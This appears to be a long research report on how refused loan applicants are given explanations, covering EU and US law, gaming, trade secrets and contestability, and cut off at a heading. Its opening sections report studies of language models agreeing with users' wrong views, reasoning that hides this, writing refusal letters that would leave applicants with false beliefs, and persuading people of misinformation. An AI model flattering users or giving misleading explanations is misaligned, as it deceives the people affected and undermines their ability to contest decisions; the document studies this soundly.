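Language models often agree with a user's stated view even when it is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an earlier test of seven model families in which a simple statement of opinion led models to agree with a wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that the opinion caused most of this effect and that the user's claimed expertise hardly mattered. If this also holds for explanations, an applicant who writes "I suppose it was my income" could influence the reply more than one who writes "I am a lawyer".

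Sycophancy also affects the reasons models give. According to *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), step-by-step reasoning makes sycophantic answers less common but can disguise those that remain. On factual questions, the reasoning often supported one answer and then switched abruptly to the user's. On questions of opinion, it tended to present only one side. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) examined 1,462 sentences that had steered a small reasoning model towards users' wrong answers, and classed 41% of them as plausible but false reasoning.

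Removing sycophancy from a lender's model could harm applicants. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that when researchers disabled the small set of weights behind sycophancy, the models also became worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources. An applicant who points out that she has been in her job for four years, not two, needs the model to consider the correction.

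In these studies the answer changes along with the reasons, so they don't show whether a model would explain one fixed decision differently to different people. The closest evidence comes from experiments that fix the decision and change a detail about the person it concerns. When Van den Bulck and colleagues relabelled non-white law school applicants as white, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's letters with a statement that race and gender had played no part in the decision fell from 38% to 10%. Letters with this statement mentioned fewer other facts about the applicant. In the student data, labelling a student as having bad health raised GPT-4o mini's mentions of health from 2% to 44%, although its instructions stated that the predictive model had not used health.

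Those letters went to the people they described, so the label changed both who the letter was about and who read it. Veldanda also kept decisions fixed and compared 400 pairs of explanations, changing only the person's demographic details within each pair. The paired explanations differed in length by 30 words on average. But Veldanda tested the absolute size of each difference against zero, so almost any variation would count as significant, even if it favoured no group.

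No experiment seems to have kept a language model's own decision fixed and changed only who asks about it. Such an experiment could start with a few hundred loan applications that a model has already decided. The researchers would change the inputs one at a time to learn which facts affected each decision. They would then ask "Why did you refuse this application?" in separate copies of the saved conversation that differ only in one sentence saying who is asking.

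| Sentence added to the question | What it would test |
|---|---|
| "I am the applicant", "I work for the regulator" or "I am buying the loans" | The listener's role |
| "I think it was the income" or "I think it was the address" | The listener's belief |
| None, with the question repeated several times | How much the reasons vary by chance |

The main measure would be how often the reply mentions the address, both when the address affected the decision and when it did not. The second group of cases is needed because a model might cite the address whenever a regulator asks, even if it had no effect. Suppose the address had mattered and the model mentioned it in 80% of replies to regulators but 30% of replies to applicants, while the rate varied by only 5 points when the same listener repeated the question. The explanation would then clearly depend on the listener. A fixed word limit would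 rule out the possibility that replies to regulators mention the address more often only because they are longer.

### How people respond to deceptive explanations

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) describes a randomised experiment with 1,192 people and 23,840 observations. Participants rated their belief in true and false news headlines before and after seeing output from GPT-3, an early language model. Some saw only a wrong label, such as "true" for a false headline, while others also saw an explanation for that label. The deceptive explanations were more convincing than honest ones and could strengthen belief in misinformation.

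*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports four studies in which people named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a language model randomly assigned to argue for or against it. The models that argued for the theories could persuade people to believe them. Afterwards, a second conversation corrected any false claims.

In both cases the researchers told the model which side to argue, and the subject was not a decision about the participant. A refused loan applicant has more reason to doubt what she reads than someone rating headlines, but less chance of checking it, because she can't look up the lender's formula as she could a news story.

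### Deception without a deceiver

Some of the letters that models wrote in Van den Bulck and colleagues' study would have given applicants false beliefs, although nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. Such letters are deceptive by Abramowitz and Mattei's definition, which does not depend on intention, but they are not lies or palters, because no one meant to deceive.

If responsibility required an intention to deceive, a lender could avoid responsibility for its letters by automating them. The lender is the obvious party to hold responsible, since it chose the language model, wrote the instructions, had the attributions and sent the letters. The model's developer may share the blame if it exaggerated the model's accuracy, but the developer doesn't decide which letters to send.

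The lender could also have prevented many of the errors. Pratama and Tseng suggest checking automatically that each letter names only factors the language model received, gives their directions correctly, and includes the strongest one. If a letter fails, the lender can send a standard template instead. A more accurate language model would help too, although Van den Bulck and colleagues found that accuracy rose with price. They also note that a lender may have a good reason to prefer a small model, because it can run one on its own computers without sending applicants' data elsewhere.

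A harmless-sounding target can lead to slanted letters even if no one chooses to hide a fact. Suppose the lender tries several sets of instructions and keeps the set that leads to the fewest complaints. Letters that mention the district are likely to cause complaints, so the instructions it keeps will probably produce letters that omit the district. The lender is still responsible, because it chose the target and could have read the letters. The check for the strongest factor would reveal the omission if the lender compared the applicant with everyone it had approved, but not if it compared her with her neighbours in district A.

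## What the law requires each audience to be told

The law limits what lenders can leave out of a refusal letter, whether a person or an AI system writes it. In the European Union and the United States, a refused applicant can demand reasons, and certain authorities can demand the records behind them. An investor's right to information depends on securities law and the contract of sale. These audiences can therefore lawfully receive different accounts of the same refusal, and it is mostly up to the authorities to notice if the accounts are inconsistent.

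### The right to know the logic involved

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has special rules for decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect someone, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan. The person affected can ask the responsible organisation for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In most cases, she can also ask for a human to step in, give her view and contest the decision.

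Lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), ruling that it does. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company, had found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet had told her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting", and it argued in court that its trade secrets excused it from telling her more.

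In October 2019 an Austrian court found that this was not enough. The City of Vienna had to enforce the decision but refused, because it thought the company had already met its duty, although the company had added nothing since the ruling. CK challenged the city's refusal, and the court that heard her challenge noticed that two audiences had apparently received opposite accounts of her. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment behind the original refusal treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month.

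An expert appointed by that court drew up a list of what CK should receive:

- the personal data used to score her
- the formula
- the value she got for each factor
- the ranges within which different data earned the same value
- other scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest

The Court of Justice did not go that far. It held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because most people could not follow them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to give her a counterfactual explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the two assessments did differ, Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain the difference.

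The word "actually" matters for the loan case because explaining the refusal with the invented 80-point rule, which the lender did not apply, would breach the GDPR. The lender's real formula is only one line long, so it may be one of the few that a lender could simply print in the letter.

### What happens to a trade secret

The applicant still can't tell whether the explanation describes the rule actually applied. CK's expert wanted her to have other people's scores for that purpose, but those scores are other people's personal data, and the company regarded its method as a secret. The Court's solution has three steps:

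1. The company gives the information it considers protected to the data protection authority or a court.
2. The authority or court weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's secrets and other people's privacy.
3. It decides how much the person may see, which may be all of the information or only part of it.

The company therefore can't decide for itself that a secret outweighs the explanation, and a country can't decide this in advance for every case. Austrian law had generally denied people access when disclosure would compromise a business secret, and the Court held that this was incompatible with the GDPR. The GDPR's preamble also states that protecting secrets should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information".

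This procedure discloses information in tiers. The applicant gets a short account, while an authority whose staff are bound to secrecy sees the material behind it. If the lender sent the authority its formula, an official who compared it with the income letter would see that the letter left out the district. The procedure is therefore better at catching selective disclosure than instructions to write clearly are.

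The process is also slow, and it starts only if somebody complains. More than five years passed between the Austrian decision in CK's favour and the Court's ruling. CK had reason to be suspicious because a company had refused her a phone contract even though her credit report was favourable, but the applicant who receives the income letter has no similar reason to suspect a problem.

*Explanation < Justification* (Gillis and Simons, 2019) criticises this reliance on individuals. It argues that an institution should justify its whole way of making decisions to someone with the power to punish it, and that the form of the explanation should depend on who is justifying what to whom. Gillis and Simons think regulators are better placed than isolated individuals to receive such justifications. In the loan case, this seems right for the district penalty, which affects everyone in district A. It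 is less convincing for an error in the applicant's own record, because she is the person most likely to spot it.

### The new consumer credit rules

The GDPR right applies only when a machine makes the decision alone. A lender might try to avoid it by having a clerk approve each refusal, but the Court held in *SCHUFA* (2023) that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

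The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, largely closes this gap for ordinary consumer loans. EU directives work through national laws, and Austria's is the Consumer Credit Act 2026, according to *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), a statement from the Austrian retail association Handelsverband. Article 18 of the directive, which Lawplayer reproduces, gives the applicant rights whenever an assessment of her creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if a clerk signs off on the decision. She can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and request a review.

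The lender must tell the applicant about the refusal without delay. If it used automated processing, it must also tell her that, and inform her of her right to a human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision. If the refusal was based on a credit database, the lender must name the database and the categories of data it took into account. It must also keep records of its procedures and the information it used, which an authority should be able to examine if it investigates later.

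The directive also requires lenders to base assessments on relevant information about income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances", and bars them from using sensitive data such as ethnic origin. A lender could argue that an address is an economic circumstance, but this would be hard to defend when the address mainly separates an ethnic minority from everyone else. A letter that truthfully cites the district might therefore admit a breach of the directive, which gives the lender a strong reason to cite income instead.

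### What the AI Act adds, and when

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains another right to an explanation. It applies to decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. A person who believes such a decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken" (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). Systems that assess creditworthiness are on the high-risk list.

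It is unclear when lenders must start complying with Article 86. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. As Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows, the amendment kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 and did not postpone Article 86. But it did postpone the rules that determine which systems on the list count as high-risk, along with most of the duties attached to those systems, until 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until then. The applicant could answer that Article 86 is in force and that credit scoring is plainly on the list. No court seems to have decided the point.

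Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use by December 2027 only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A private lender could therefore keep an old scoring system outside the Act by not changing its design significantly. The lender's formula might not be covered anyway, because if somebody wrote its weights by hand, it is probably not an "AI system" under the Act. The GDPR and the credit directive, however, apply to any automated processing of personal data.

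Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. According to *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, this means that Article 86 does not apply wherever the GDPR right does. For consumer loans, the credit directive now covers most of what the GDPR right does not, so Article 86 will probably matter more for jobs and university places. BEUC also warns that people should not receive "fragmented or contradictory information" depending on which law they cite. The applicant could use the three overlapping rights to send the lender three requests and compare the answers.

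The Act may do more for the authorities. Once the high-risk rules apply, the body supervising a system can demand its documentation and, in limited circumstances, its source code. For most banks this will be the financial supervisor. An equality body, such as the ombudsman in the Finnish case, can obtain the documents through that supervisor, which must request them from the lender if necessary. A lender can be fined for giving an authority "misleading" information in reply to a request, which the rule lists separately from incorrect information. A lender whose reply to the supervisor was true but designed to mislead would therefore risk a fine, a risk that the law on refusal letters does not spell out.

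### The American duty to give principal reasons

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, whether or not a computer was involved. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, normally give a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses her, it must either give its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days.

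The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Citing "internal standards" or saying that her score was too low isn't enough, so a letter that gives only her score and the threshold would be unlawful. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually scored, and that the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

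The commentary describes two acceptable reference groups for finding the principal reasons in a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. It may use another method only if the results are substantially similar. The comparisons might look like this, with invented averages for the two groups.

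| Points for | The applicant | People who just passed | Her difference | All applicants | Her difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 45 | −5 | 52 | −12 |
| Years in job | 20 | 20 | 0 | 25 | −5 |
| District | −20 | −3 | −17 | −4 | −16 |
| Score | 40 | 62 | −22 | 73 | −33 |

The district ranks first either way. Comparing the applicant only with her neighbours would remove it from the explanation, but the lender could not use that method because its results would not be substantially similar. American law has therefore long restricted one of the freedoms that Bordt and colleagues worried about.

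The restriction has a gap. If 80% of the lender's applicants lived in district A, comparing her with all applicants would put the district's contribution at only −4 points, because the method measures how unusual she is rather than what would have changed the decision. The lender might then leave the district out as a minor factor, even though it would have approved her without the penalty.

An American notice can also be very brief, because the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. "Place of residence" and "income" might be enough, with no figures. She would learn that her address mattered, but not that it lowered her score by 20 points or that a different address would have got her the loan. The European ruling suggests that she should be given this missing information, while the American rules are stricter about which factors the lender must name. A regulator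 that combined the two would leave a lender much less room to mislead.

If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires further details, including the name of the agency that supplied the report and any credit score the lender used. None of this entitles the applicant to the formula. Government examiners who supervise the lender can inspect its records, policies and models, and generally keep what they learn confidential. Regulation B requires lenders to keep the records of a consumer's application for 25 months after telling her the decision, so an examiner can compare old refusal notices with the scores that led to them. The Earnest case shows that state officials can also act on inaccurate notices.

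### Federal guidance and state AI laws

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes Regulation B, told lenders in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that using a complicated algorithm does not excuse vague or inaccurate reasons. A new administration can easily withdraw such guidance, and the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. The duty to give reasons is harder to remove because it comes from the statute and Regulation B.

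The law on the district penalty itself is less settled. In November 2025 the bureau proposed removing from Regulation B the rule that a policy can be discriminatory because of its unequal effects alone. Without that rule, a regulator would have to show that the lender intended to treat an ethnic minority differently or used the district as a stand-in for ethnicity. But the lender would still have to name the district in its letter, because that duty applies whether or not the factor is lawful.

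State AI laws add little for borrowers, so a refused borrower is still better off relying on the older federal duty. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, would have required organisations to state the principal reasons for unfavourable decisions made with high-risk AI. In 2025 the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026 while lawmakers argued over how to rewrite it, so a lender there has to check the text currently in force. California's rules, which have a compliance date of 1 January 2027, give people access to information about the logic of automated decisions. They cover lending in principle, but California's privacy act exempts data already covered by the federal financial privacy law, which includes most of what a lender collects from applicants. In December 2025 the president also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

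### Gaming the rule

"Gaming the rule", the most common reason given for telling applicants less, covers very different behaviour. An applicant who gets a better-paid job after reading her letter becomes more likely to repay, while one who forges a payslip changes only the lender's record of her. Moving out of district A is an honest change, but it does not improve her ability to repay. Counting that move in her favour is a fault in the rule, and hiding the rule would not correct it.

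Experiments and field studies have found both improvement and deceit. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) reports an experiment with more than 400,000 US student loan borrowers. Those who were sent messages saying they could look up their credit score paid late less often, and their scores rose, though the effects were small. This is encouraging evidence of real improvement, but the borrowers learned about their own scores, not about a particular lender's rule.

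The best-known example of deceit comes from Colombia, where the government used a points formula to decide who was poor enough for social programmes. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that scores suddenly began to cluster just on the qualifying side of the threshold around the time local officials received the formula. The clustering was greater where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that officials were doing favours for voters. So in this case, keeping the formula from applicants would not have helped, because the officials who had it were the ones who needed watching.

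Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tested a third possibility in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. In a field experiment in Kenya, people could earn money by changing how they used their phones to get a certain classification from an algorithm. When people knew the rules, those that accounted for how easily people could change each behaviour worked better than ordinary ones. A lender worried about gaming can therefore rely more on facts that are hard to fake, instead of keeping the rule secret.

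None of these studies counted how many refused applicants improve their finances and how many lie after reading an explanation, and no other study seems to have done so. A lender that cites gaming should therefore have some evidence of its own. It also has defences against false information. The European directive requires lenders to verify the information they use where appropriate. A lender generally can't cancel a loan because it assessed the borrower badly, but it can if she knowingly falsified her information. Income and years in the job are easy to check against payslips and contracts. The risk of false addresses would disappear if the lender dropped the penalty.

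### Privacy, trade secrets and security

Other people's privacy is a good reason to withhold her neighbours' files from the applicant, but not to withhold averages such as those in the table, which could identify someone only if a group was very small. Privacy protects the applicant too. An investor who buys approved loans doesn't need a rejected applicant's file, and the lender would usually have no lawful basis for sending it.

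Trade secrets are harder to protect than the legal procedure suggests, because useful explanations reveal the decision rule. Suppose three refused applicants know that the lender adds up points for income, years and district. If each learns how much more income they would have needed, comparing those amounts could help them work out the rule.

| Applicant | Income in euros | Years in job | In district A? | Extra income needed in euros |
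|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40,000 | 4 | Yes | 20,000 |
| Second | 40,000 | 2 | No | 10,000 |
| Third | 30,000 | 3 | No | 15,000 |

Anyone who compares the three letters can work out the whole formula. The second applicant would have needed an income of 50,000 euros with two years in the job, and the third 45,000 with three. One more year is therefore worth 5,000 euros of income, or 5 points. The threshold must be 60 points, 50 for income and 10 for two years in the job. With four years in the job, the first applicant should have needed only 40,000 euros, but she needed 60,000, so the district must have lowered her score by 20 points.

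It would take far more letters to reveal the rule behind a complicated model with hundreds of inputs, and a trade-secret claim would be more realistic there. A lender using a simple scorecard has to accept that the kind of explanation the European Court recommended will eventually give the rule away. The lender could send vaguer letters, but that would protect the secret at the applicant's expense, and the GDPR leaves that decision to the authority or court.

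Security justifies secrecy for some parts of a system better than for others. If the lender also checks for stolen identities, publishing those checks in detail would help criminals more than honest applicants. But the lender can keep the fraud checks secret and still explain the credit score. The district penalty has nothing to do with fraud, so a lender that withheld it on security grounds would be using security as an excuse to avoid an awkward disclosure.

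### One refusal under both systems

Suppose the lender refuses the applicant in December 2026, using only its formula. The table shows what each audience could expect under EU rules, and under American rules if the refusal happened in the United States.

| Audience | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | On request, which of her data the lender used and how; notice of her right to a human review | The specific principal reasons, including the district |
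| Data protection authority | On demand, the formula, the data and anything else it needs for its task | No direct equivalent |
| Financial supervisor or examiner | Records of the lender's procedures and of the information it used | Records, policies, models and past notices |
| An investor in a securitisation | Data on the loans in the pool and, for some types of deal, the full lending standards | For publicly registered deals, a description of the lending criteria |

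An investor's right to information depends on the transaction. In a securitisation, a company bundles loans and sells investors a share of the repayments. EU rules require data on each loan, and to use the official label "simple, transparent and standardised", the seller must also fully disclose its lending standards, which would include the district penalty. An investor who buys a batch of loans outright has to rely mainly on the contract, so a careful buyer would ask for the formula and a warranty that it complies with discrimination law.

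American securities law also treats silence differently from half-truths. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the main anti-fraud rule, but can sue if the omission makes something else the company said misleading. Under that rule, a seller of securities might not be liable if it said nothing about its lending criteria, but could be if it wrote "we lend on the basis of income and job history" and left out the district. No general rule against half-truths protects the refused applicant, although the duty to name every principal reason has much the same effect.

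A letter that mentions only income would not satisfy the duty to the applicant in either system. In the United States, it would leave out the factor that hurt her most. Under the GDPR, she must be able to understand which of her data the lender used, and *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, adds "and how they have been used". The letter would not meet either of these GDPR requirements.

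The fuller version, "with 20,000 euros more a year, you would have received the loan", is a closer case in Europe. A national court would probably reject the letter for omitting her address, though the ruling leaves some room to accept it. The lender could point out that the Court suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result. But the Court was referring to the personal data "taken into account", which here included her address. Her address is also her best ground for contesting the decision, so an explanation meant to help her do that can hardly omit it.

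A lawful letter might still not tell the applicant what to do with the information. Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025), in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, distinguish information about people's legal rights from information they could use in a legal case. The 20-point penalty is useful evidence, but the applicant may not recognise it as such unless someone tells her that it is illegal for a lender to penalise her for her ethnicity. The paper also treats lawyers as an audience with needs of their own, since a lawyer may obtain a company's audit data and still be unable to interpret it. The European directive requires the lender to tell the applicant how to contest the refusal, and an American notice must state that discrimination in lending is illegal and name the agency that enforces the law, but neither the European letter nor the American notice has to connect that information to her address.

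## Whether explanations help people contest decisions

A right to contest a refusal does little for an applicant who can't say what was wrong with it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, therefore define a decision as contestable if the person affected has information she can use as a basis for demanding that the decision-maker revoke it. "Revoke" also covers milder remedies, such as reviewing the decision or running the system again on corrected data. The information must show a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, but it doesn't have to prove that the decision was wrong.

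### Contestability, recourse and justification

The income letter offers the applicant recourse but no grounds for demanding that the lender revoke the refusal. Huang and Grote point out that the facts useful for these two purposes rarely overlap. Recourse depends on facts she can change, such as her income, while a challenge more often rests on facts that she can't easily change and that the lender should not have used, such as her race or sex.

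Advice about recourse also assumes that the decision was sound and that the applicant should change. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that post-hoc explanations can make decision subjects seem in control when they are not, so that they get part of the blame for the outcome. An applicant who hears only about her income may well blame herself for the refusal.

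To justify using its formula at all, the lender and its experts have to show that it is accurate and fair across all applicants. An applicant who contests a decision has to find the error in her own case. A formula that is right about 95% of people may still be wrong about her, so a good justification of the formula doesn't settle her case.

Huang and Grote assume for simplicity that a machine makes the decision alone. If a clerk makes the final decision, the applicant would also need to know how the clerk interpreted her score.

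### Errors that counterfactuals expose

Counterfactuals expose discrimination better than they expose other kinds of error. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whose applications for low-skill service jobs were screened with personality tests. The relevant counterfactual is that he would have got an interview if he had done better on the test. He could hardly claim discrimination if that were false, but he would also have to show that his illness lowered his test score and that it didn't affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point. A counterfactual such as "you would have got an interview if you were white" might need no such support.

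The district counterfactual falls between these two. It shows that the applicant was denied the loan because of her address, but she also has to point out who lives in district A.

A model can also apply a sound general pattern to someone it doesn't fit. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. The model would have rated him differently if he ate meat, which makes sense because vegans often get too little iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The counterfactual helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see why the pattern doesn't apply.

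Errors in the data are the hardest to find this way, because which counterfactual helps depends on which entry is wrong. Suppose the lender recorded an income of 40,000 euros for someone who earns 60,000. A letter stating that 20,000 euros more would have been enough would reveal the mistake immediately, while a letter about more years in the job would not. So the income letter, which hides the district penalty, would be the best one for this applicant. Huang and Grote recommend the simpler solution of showing people their records and asking whether the records are correct.

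### Which counterfactuals count

Huang and Grote argue that a lender can't answer a complaint about the district by pointing out that a small change in income would also have been enough. In their example, a company would have hired Kenji if he had either had one more year of experience or been white. He can object to the role of race even if a program ranks the extra year as the smaller change, because any measure of "smallest" is open to dispute. They make the same point about explanations that give only the main reason for a decision, since Kenji can have a complaint about race even if it wasn't the main reason.

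The lender would therefore have to disclose every counterfactual that involves a forbidden fact, including combinations. Suppose the lender took off 10 points for the district and 10 for being under 30, instead of 20 for the district alone. A young applicant who scored 40 would reach only 50 if only one fact were different, but would reach 60 and get the loan if both were. Testing one fact at a time would miss this. With ten yes-or-no facts there are 1,023 combinations to check, so a complete list would be too long for a letter.

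### Letting applicants test their own counterfactuals

Huang and Grote propose a "multi-shot" approach, in which decision subjects can test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. The applicant could enter her own income and years in the job with an address outside district A, and see the refusal turn into an approval. Because she would choose what to test, the lender couldn't pick the counterfactuals that suited it. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes a similar right, called "counterfactual interrogation", for people who haven't gone to court.

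The number of tests has to be limited because the answers reveal information about the model and possibly about the people whose data trained it. Even with a limit, answers that included a score would give away the lender's simple formula as easily as a few exact refusal letters would. Answers of only "approved" or "refused" would reveal much less, but one would still be enough to expose the district penalty.

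A bigger problem is that she may not think of testing her address. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with an unexplained headache who knows her own habits but not which of them matter. They suggest that case workers with legal and statistical knowledge could ask people affected by decisions the right questions, as a good doctor would, and that lenders could publish which facts their models rely on most.

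A case worker who had already seen several refusals from district A would probably use the first test on the address. Involving case workers would make the proposal much more useful but also more expensive, and they would need to be independent of the lender. Huang and Grote acknowledge the cost and leave open how much of it is reasonable. They also warn that well-off applicants may be better able to use what they learn to manipulate the system.

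### Four levels of contestability

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask a stricter question, namely what evidence should make a lender reverse its decision by the lender's own standards. They compare three decisions, where 1 means approval and 0 means refusal:

- d* = 1 if the applicant would in fact repay.
- d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, where x stands for her true facts, p(x) is the real probability that someone with those facts repays, and τ is the threshold the lender has chosen.
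- d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, where x̃ stands for the facts in the lender's file and p̂ is the model's estimate.

The last is the decision the lender actually makes. It can differ from d(x) because the file or the model is wrong. Even d(x) can differ from d*, since some people with good prospects default and some with poor prospects repay. This gives four levels of contestability, listed from strongest to weakest.

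| Level | What the applicant can show | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender is wrong about whether she would repay | Important facts that the model didn't consider |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true facts justify a different decision | Corrected data, or disagreement between equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about her or someone similar | Counterfactuals, or rules that fix the model's decision |
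| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for her or someone similar | LIME |

Explanations reach even the two lowest levels only when they conflict with a sound intuition. In an example using the German Credit data, a model refused an applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved one of 1,382. Most people would expect a larger loan to be harder to get, and two such similar requests to get the same answer, so the model has probably made a mistake. But the mistake could be the approval of the larger loan, in which case the refusal was right.

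Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the intuition is correct. They construct a case in which people's real chances of repaying range from 0 to 1 and the lender should approve those above 0.5. The lender's faulty model instead approves those between 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses someone with a chance of 0.2 but approves someone very similar, with a chance of 0.26. The two should be treated alike, by refusing both.

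The German Credit example comes from a poor model. The model was right 68% of the time on data in which 70% of borrowers were good risks, so approving everyone would have been more accurate. Better models may produce fewer such oddities.

The argument is sound, but it concerns when a challenge should succeed, while Huang and Grote ask only when a decision should be reviewed. A model that treats larger loans more favorably than slightly smaller ones would seem to justify a review. The two papers' positions are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest.

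The four levels also leave out the applicant's best argument, which is that the lender should not use an applicant's district at all. If people in district A do default more often, the refusal may be correct by the lender's standards, and she might have no claim at any level. A counterfactual still supports her objection directly, because it describes the lender's rule and doesn't depend on whether she would repay. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can contest decisions on such ethical grounds but deliberately set those grounds aside. Their conclusion that explanations reach only the lowest two levels therefore applies to errors of prediction, not to discrimination.

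### When equally good models disagree

The same data and methods can produce many models that are about equally accurate but disagree about particular people. The differences may come from choices as arbitrary as a random seed. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that if a lender has no reason to prefer its own model to the others, an applicant can use the models' disagreement about her as evidence to contest the decision.

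Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, of which 60 refuse her and 40 approve her. If approval is the right decision given her facts, 60 of the models are wrong. If refusal is right, 40 are wrong. Either way, a model picked at random from this set has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. In general, the chance is at least the smaller of the two shares:

probability of error ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse).

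This is stronger evidence than an odd counterfactual because it concerns the applicant herself rather than someone similar to her. But the 40% measures how unreliable the lender's way of building models is in her case, not the probability that this refusal was wrong, which the disagreement alone can't establish. Agreement doesn't prove much either, because all 100 models could penalise district A if they learned from the same biased records.

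The lender in the loan case may have written its formula by hand, so there may be no set of models to compare. But suppose that it had fitted the formula to past loans, and that a version without the district penalty predicted repayment just as well. The applicant would score 60 under that version and get the loan. The lender would then find it hard to argue that it needed the penalty.

The other two kinds of evidence are easier to understand. The first is proof that the applicant's file is wrong. If the model approves her on the corrected facts, the lender can refuse her only by doubting its own model. The second is a relevant fact that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better job. The lender usually has no formula for weighing such evidence, so the two sides have to negotiate.

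Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the predictions are as good as possible. As stated, this holds only for a decision threshold of 50%. Suppose a lender requires a 75% chance of repayment and approves a group of applicants who each have an 80% chance, so it is wrong about 20% of them. New evidence then shows that half the group has a 70% chance and the other half 90%. The lender now refuses the first half, wrongly in 70% of cases, and approves the second half, wrongly in 10%, so it is wrong about 40% of the group overall. The lender still benefits if it considers a default three times as bad as a wrongful refusal, as its threshold implies, but more evidence won't always benefit applicants as a group.

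### Feeling fairly treated

An explanation could make the applicant feel fairly treated, make her want to appeal, help her notice that the decision was wrong, or help her win the appeal. One can happen without the others. For instance, the income letter might make her feel fairly treated because it leaves out the reason she has to complain.

Most of the experimental evidence concerns feelings of fairness. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 people a story about Kim, whose application for a loan a bank had rejected. The researchers randomly varied four things:

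- whether the story explained the decision, with the weight of each fact and some counterfactuals
- whether a bank employee checked the cases the system was unsure about
- whether Kim could appeal, either by objecting and adding information or by asking a different person for a new decision
- whether the loan was for a house or a holiday

Explanations made people rate the information Kim received as much fairer, and a right to appeal made them rate the procedure as fairer. Human checking had no detectable effect on either rating. Explanations also did not make the right to appeal seem more valuable, with the data favouring "no difference" by about 13 to 1.

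Even with a right to appeal, participants did not think Kim had much of a say. The table gives their average ratings on a scale from −3 to 3.

| Kim's right to appeal | Kim could express views | Kim could influence the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Object and add information | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| New decision by another person | −0.65 | −1.30 |

These participants read about a stranger being refused, and none of them had to write an appeal. An explanation might matter more to someone who had to write one. Everyone in the explanation group also got the same explanation, and there was no hidden penalty for them to discover.

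Two earlier projects tested different kinds of appeal. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, by Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, reports a large online experiment on decisions to remove social media content. According to Yurrita and colleagues, none of the appeal designs made people consider the decisions fairer. The two kinds of appeal in Kim's story came from work by Lyons and colleagues, who compared how fair different forms of review seemed. That comparison can show which kind of review people prefer, but not whether any review is better than none.

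### Wanting to appeal

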